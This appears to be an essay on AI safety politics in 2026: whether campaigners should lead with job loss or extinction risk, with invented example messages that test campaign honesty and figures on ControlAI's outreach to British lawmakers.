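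Safety advocates could side with AI companies instead of campaigning on job loss. Many safety researchers agree with the industry that advanced AI could make life far better, and disagree mainly about how easily it could go wrong. If advocates fitted their proposals into the plans of people already in power, they might not need to win an election. But if voters turned on the industry, a new government might throw out the safety rules along with everything else the industry had supported.

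Or they could stay out of the fight and offer technical advice to both sides. But politicians have little reason to take risks for a cause that helps neither party, and Leicht doubts that anything as costly as a slowdown could pass quietly. Also, once a few safety groups side with one party, the other may stop believing that the rest are neutral.

By late 2026, Humans First was organising on both the left and the right, while other safety groups still offered quiet advice. The November elections made it risky to rely on one party. Democrats won Congress, but Trump keeps his veto over federal AI legislation, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Until he leaves office, a safety law needs either his signature or two-thirds of both chambers.

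### How jobs could push catastrophe out

Leicht went further in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, arguing against building any mass movement for AI safety. People who join a movement commit to a simple demand and may feel betrayed if its leaders change it, but safety policy has to keep changing with the technology. By his account, a movement built in 2023 around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025.

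He draws a comparison with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people who disliked the EU for very different reasons. It worked because they all wanted the same thing throughout. After the referendum, UKIP, the party most associated with the cause, couldn't carry that support over to other issues.

A movement can change its demands more easily if its members can see whether the problem is getting better. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without seeming to abandon the cause. Nobody can measure how much the risk of extinction from AI fell last year. Some apparent victories might increase it, such as a rule that led companies to use advanced models only inside their own laboratories.

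A campaign that led with jobs could track the unemployment rate, but a low rate wouldn't mean that AI was under control. If the rate jumped to 10%, members would probably want benefits and hiring rules before protections against catastrophic risk.

Leicht expects other causes to take over too, since anger at corporations, inequality and damage to the environment are easier to turn into demands than loss of control. A politician could then satisfy a public that wants "AI regulation" with a law that does nothing about catastrophe.

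Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks staying out of politics would be worse. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that show up will shape the result. If the safety community doesn't take part, he said, "its concerns will be left out". The Great American AI Act supports his point, because it combines help for workers with an override of state safety laws. But safety groups also need enough influence within a coalition to stop their allies from trading away the clauses on catastrophic risk.

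In a related reply, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions decide it with little regard for what people want. In the United States, that would leave AI policy to technology lobbyists and an administration that favours them. The industry has plenty of money for this. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, said it had raised $140 million but had formally reported just over half of that.

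*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories in November. That helps the case for making AI a more prominent public issue, though beating the industry's candidates falls far short of passing a law to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Leicht is open to some organising around jobs, but he prefers narrow groups that can credibly speak for one set of people. He suggests they could work on labour or artists' copyright. His model is Encode, a youth group that has also worked on legislation on child sexual abuse material. A translators' association can't be captured by translators' concerns, because it exists to represent them. But it also has no reason of its own to ask for a law on catastrophic risk, so someone would have to persuade it.

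### Support that looks manufactured

In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht attributes the vote to opposition from people such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, which senators believed was genuine. PauseAI also campaigned against the ban, but on a much smaller scale than Bannon.

He thinks the result might have been different if safety groups had spent the previous months building a populist movement. To a senator, 5,000 protesters matter mainly as a sign of how millions of others feel, and they are a weaker sign if a safety funder paid to organise them. Leicht reported that senior officials were already watching where AI safety money went and dismissing advice they could trace to the major funders.

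Some movement builders answer that public support matters in an election no matter who encouraged it. That's true on election day, but a senator who has to vote on a bill a year earlier can only guess how much that support will matter.

Anger about jobs is harder to dismiss as fake than fear of superintelligence, since unions were fighting automation long before anyone funded AI safety. But if a safety group presents itself as a workers' group, a reporter who traces its donors could make real workers look like props. Naming its funders and purpose from the start would leave much less to reveal, which is also a reason to avoid the kind of secret strategy Sterri and Skjelbred considered.

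Leicht also fears that opponents will blame respectable organisations for a movement's worst moments. Direct appeals about catastrophic risk carry this danger at least as much as warnings about jobs do. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he called burning down the laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman, who said he regretted the language, was talking about the danger to people's lives, not their jobs. Transformer also reported that the man police arrested after the April 2026 firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house had written about existential risk.

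### Did AI become a partisan issue in 2026?

In a 2025 essay on populism, Leicht predicted that Democrats would campaign against AI and big technology companies over jobs, because they already distrusted large corporations and the young office workers most exposed to AI tend to live in Democratic cities. Republicans would find it hard to run against a boom they were presiding over. He expected them to talk instead about blue-collar jobs building data centres, and perhaps to enjoy the thought of AI replacing "coastal elites". If he was right, a campaign that led with jobs would sound like a Democratic one.

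Democrats made AI a campaign issue against Republicans in the midterms. In late October they bought $4 million of advertising about it against incumbents in four swing House seats (Curi, 2026, *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*). But some of their best-known lines were about who holds power rather than about jobs. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes several victory speeches. Sherrod Brown, who won in Ohio, said, "I do not work for data centers." Annie Andrews of South Carolina wanted local people to make decisions about their communities, instead of "the billionaires or data center companies".

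The Republican half of the prediction is harder to judge. Trump resisted calls for more oversight, and when he launched the Stargate computing project in 2025 he promised it would create American jobs. Yet Josh Hawley called for his own data-centre moratorium soon after the election, and Bannon and dozens of other Trump allies had already asked that dangerous models require government approval. The promise of construction work may also have limited appeal. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that opponents of data-centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. It seems unlikely that all 40 were in Democratic strongholds.

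It's less clear that AI changed many votes for Congress. Chow credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted by Mills, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both could be partly right, because a voter who blamed a data centre for her electricity bill might have told a pollster that she voted on the cost of living. Still, a campaigner who claims that fear for jobs has already made AI a voting issue has to explain why so few voters named AI in Buchanan's poll.

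Buchanan's respondents were still hostile to the industry. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard a general complaint that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of people's control. A union organiser and a safety campaigner could each interpret that complaint as being about their own cause.

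Safety bills have kept some support from both parties, but the strictest one looks partisan. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill has a sponsor from each party. The Sanders-Casar bill, unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass what was then a Republican Congress. Wu (2026) treated it in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* as a cause of the Democratic Party's progressive wing.

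The job-loss frame can't be the whole reason for this, because Sanders defended the ban mainly by warning about machines that escape human control. Many Republicans would distrust almost anything he proposed. Both parties also find it easier to agree that states may regulate AI, as they did in 2025, than to agree on what a national law should require.

The argument about job loss can also be made to conservatives. A commenter on Transformer's article warned that a "purely lefty movement" won't influence a right-wing administration, and suggested talking to populist conservatives about a life on government payments, with no way to get ahead through hard work. A Republican who dreads that future probably won't support a basic income, but might support a pause in AI development. So the remedy a campaigner proposes for job loss may put off one party more than the subject itself does.

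### Three questions about honesty

A campaigner can mislead people about jobs without saying anything false. Three questions help to find out whether this has happened:

- Does the speaker believe the claim about jobs?
- Has the speaker disclosed their main worry?
- Does the policy they ask for address the harm they named?

An honest speaker expresses only as much confidence as they have. Someone who expects unemployment to stay low shouldn't quote Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment just because it frightens people, even if they attribute it correctly. Job forecasts are uncertain, so an honest speaker will often have to say that AI "could" cause large job losses, rather than that it "will".

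Disclosure is a harder question, because nobody lists every motive before asking for a signature. Suppose a campaigner who cares mainly about climate change asks people with asthma to help close a coal plant. She talks about their lungs, and closing the plant would help them breathe. It's hard to see much wrong with that. But if the owner offered to fit filters that remove the soot but not the carbon dioxide, her supporters would be satisfied and she would want to carry on. They would discover that the campaign wasn't the one they thought they had joined.

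If researchers found a way to make advanced AI safe, a worker worried about her job would still need a pause in AI development, but a safety campaigner would not. The two could then stop being allies, and the worker deserves to know this before she signs on to the campaign.

Sherman candidly disclosed his main concern when he told Transformer about his "side roads". But the disclosure has to reach the people whose support he wants, and a family like the imaginary one in Ohio may never read Transformer.

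Here is an invented message that passes on all three questions, provided the speaker believes it:

> I work for a group that thinks AI could end up killing everyone, and that's the main reason I'm here. I also think the next few models could do office work that today's models can't. We want Congress to stop companies from training more capable models until they can show those models are safe. That pause would also keep them out of your office while it lasted. It wouldn't bring back work that AI already does.

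The same campaigner might be tempted to shorten it:

> I'm worried about office jobs. The next few AI models could do work that today's models can't. Please sign our petition to stop companies from training more capable ones until they can show they're safe.

She believes every sentence, and a pause would protect some jobs for a while. But she has left out her main worry. An accountant who signed would reasonably assume that the campaign would last as long as the threat to accountants. The campaigner can fix this and still begin with jobs:

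> I'm worried about office jobs, because the next few AI models could do work that today's models can't. My biggest worry, though, is that a company will lose control of one and people will die. A pause would help with both. If the companies made their models safe, we'd stop asking for a pause, even if your job were still at risk.

Opening with jobs was never the dishonest part. She only has to mention her other reason before she asks for the signature.

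A different campaigner discloses his main worry but asks for the wrong policy:

> Employers have blamed AI for more than 142,000 job cuts so far this year. My biggest fear is that we'll lose control of AI altogether. Help us protect American jobs by making companies test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities.

Testing of this kind would protect almost no jobs. He could keep the promise about jobs and ask for a different law, such as wage insurance. If he wants the testing law, he has to drop the promise:

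> Employers have blamed AI for more than 142,000 job cuts this year, and the people who lost those jobs need help that this bill won't give them. I'm asking for your support because I'm afraid we'll lose control of AI. The bill would make companies test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities.

Both rewritten messages will probably lose some signatures. Americans ranked warnings about extinction last in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, and people who have just lost their jobs will be harder to recruit if the campaign admits that the bill won't save jobs. But a supporter who would have refused if she had known the campaign's purpose is unreliable, because she may leave when she finds out and may tell her union.

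### Saying extinction first

Nate Soares thinks campaigners worry too much about putting people off. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urged them to say what they believe, "loudly and often". He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who seems ashamed of fearing extinction teaches others that the fear is shameful. Speakers can also cite Nobel laureates and heads of AI laboratories, so they needn't talk as though the idea came from the fringe.

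He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The strongest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could start within three years.

Soares also thinks weak requests undermine strong warnings. He had advised the people drafting SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to write stronger rules. After the bill failed, a friend who had helped draft it thought a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares replied that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports, and that people can often tell when a speaker is being "fishy". His argument applies at least as well to someone who fears extinction but talks only about layoffs. Soares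 concedes, though, that the bill's failure was consistent with both his view and his friend's.

His main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He also reports that famous people rarely answered cold emails, most people working in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. The responses show that some well-informed people will take a blunt warning seriously, but they are little evidence of how a voter who has five minutes and hasn't read the book would react.

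ControlAI's campaign is a better test because it asked British lawmakers to sign a statement. The *Campaign Statement* begins by citing Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads on "the risk of extinction from AI". It then calls superintelligence a danger to national and global security and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. When ControlAI first showed them the statement, MPs and their staff predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", according to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, an account by a ControlAI staff member.

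By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares this with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 parliamentary supporters a year. ControlAI gained about 94 a year with roughly three people working on it, or about 75 a year if the count starts in September 2024, when a ControlAI staff member says the briefings began. About 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting.

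Members of a group that works with ControlAI made the assessment, and they disclose the conflict of interest. Fortune also reported more than 125 supporters in July. The conversion rate covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the subject than those who refused.

Signing was also a fairly modest step. The statement says that experts have warned of extinction, which a lawmaker can accept without sharing the fear, and it praises specialised AI for boosting growth. It doesn't call for a ban, although ControlAI now wants one. Like campaigners who lead with jobs, ControlAI is trying to move people from one position to another, in this case from supporting regulation to supporting prohibition. But the statement's first sentence discloses the danger that both policies are meant to prevent.

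In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They backed a bill drafted by ControlAI and introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government refused to support it, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. So direct appeals have won cross-party support in Britain but have not yet led to a law.

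### From legislators to the public

What worked with MPs may not work with voters on the doorstep. An MP who agrees to a briefing can question a prepared speaker face to face, and dealing with unfamiliar national problems is part of the job. MPs can also respond to the danger in ways most voters can't, by signing a statement, speaking in a debate or co-sponsoring an amendment. In March 2026, 11 MPs co-sponsored one that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. One MP interrupted a ControlAI staff member's explanation to ask what he or she could do, and the staff member has since tried to bring up practical steps earlier.

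Turnout at protests suggests that direct appeals still reach few people. PauseAI's biggest demonstration, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a protest, but the town was much smaller than London.

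ControlAI has also had some success with the public, with more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, about a quarter of them in Britain. Its British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails to politicians and others, which produced an estimated five to ten parliamentary supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Its staff gained about one supporter for every two meetings with lawmakers. On these figures, a small group that wants lawmakers' signatures should spend its time meeting them.

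Signatures alone may not be enough, however. Of the campaigns compared, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask most clearly led to a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support. ControlAI also faces an industry with far better access to government. Ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters over roughly the same period, and about one with ControlAI. Backbenchers who want to overrule ministers will probably need support from voters.

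That could tempt a campaign to talk to politicians about extinction and to the public about jobs. ControlAI's staff member advises against changing the message to suit the listener, because people notice, and puts the rule as "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." A constituent who signed a petition to save her job may well write to her MP about it. If the campaign has just told the MP that the petition is about human extinction, either she or the MP will feel deceived, unless the campaign gave them both reasons.
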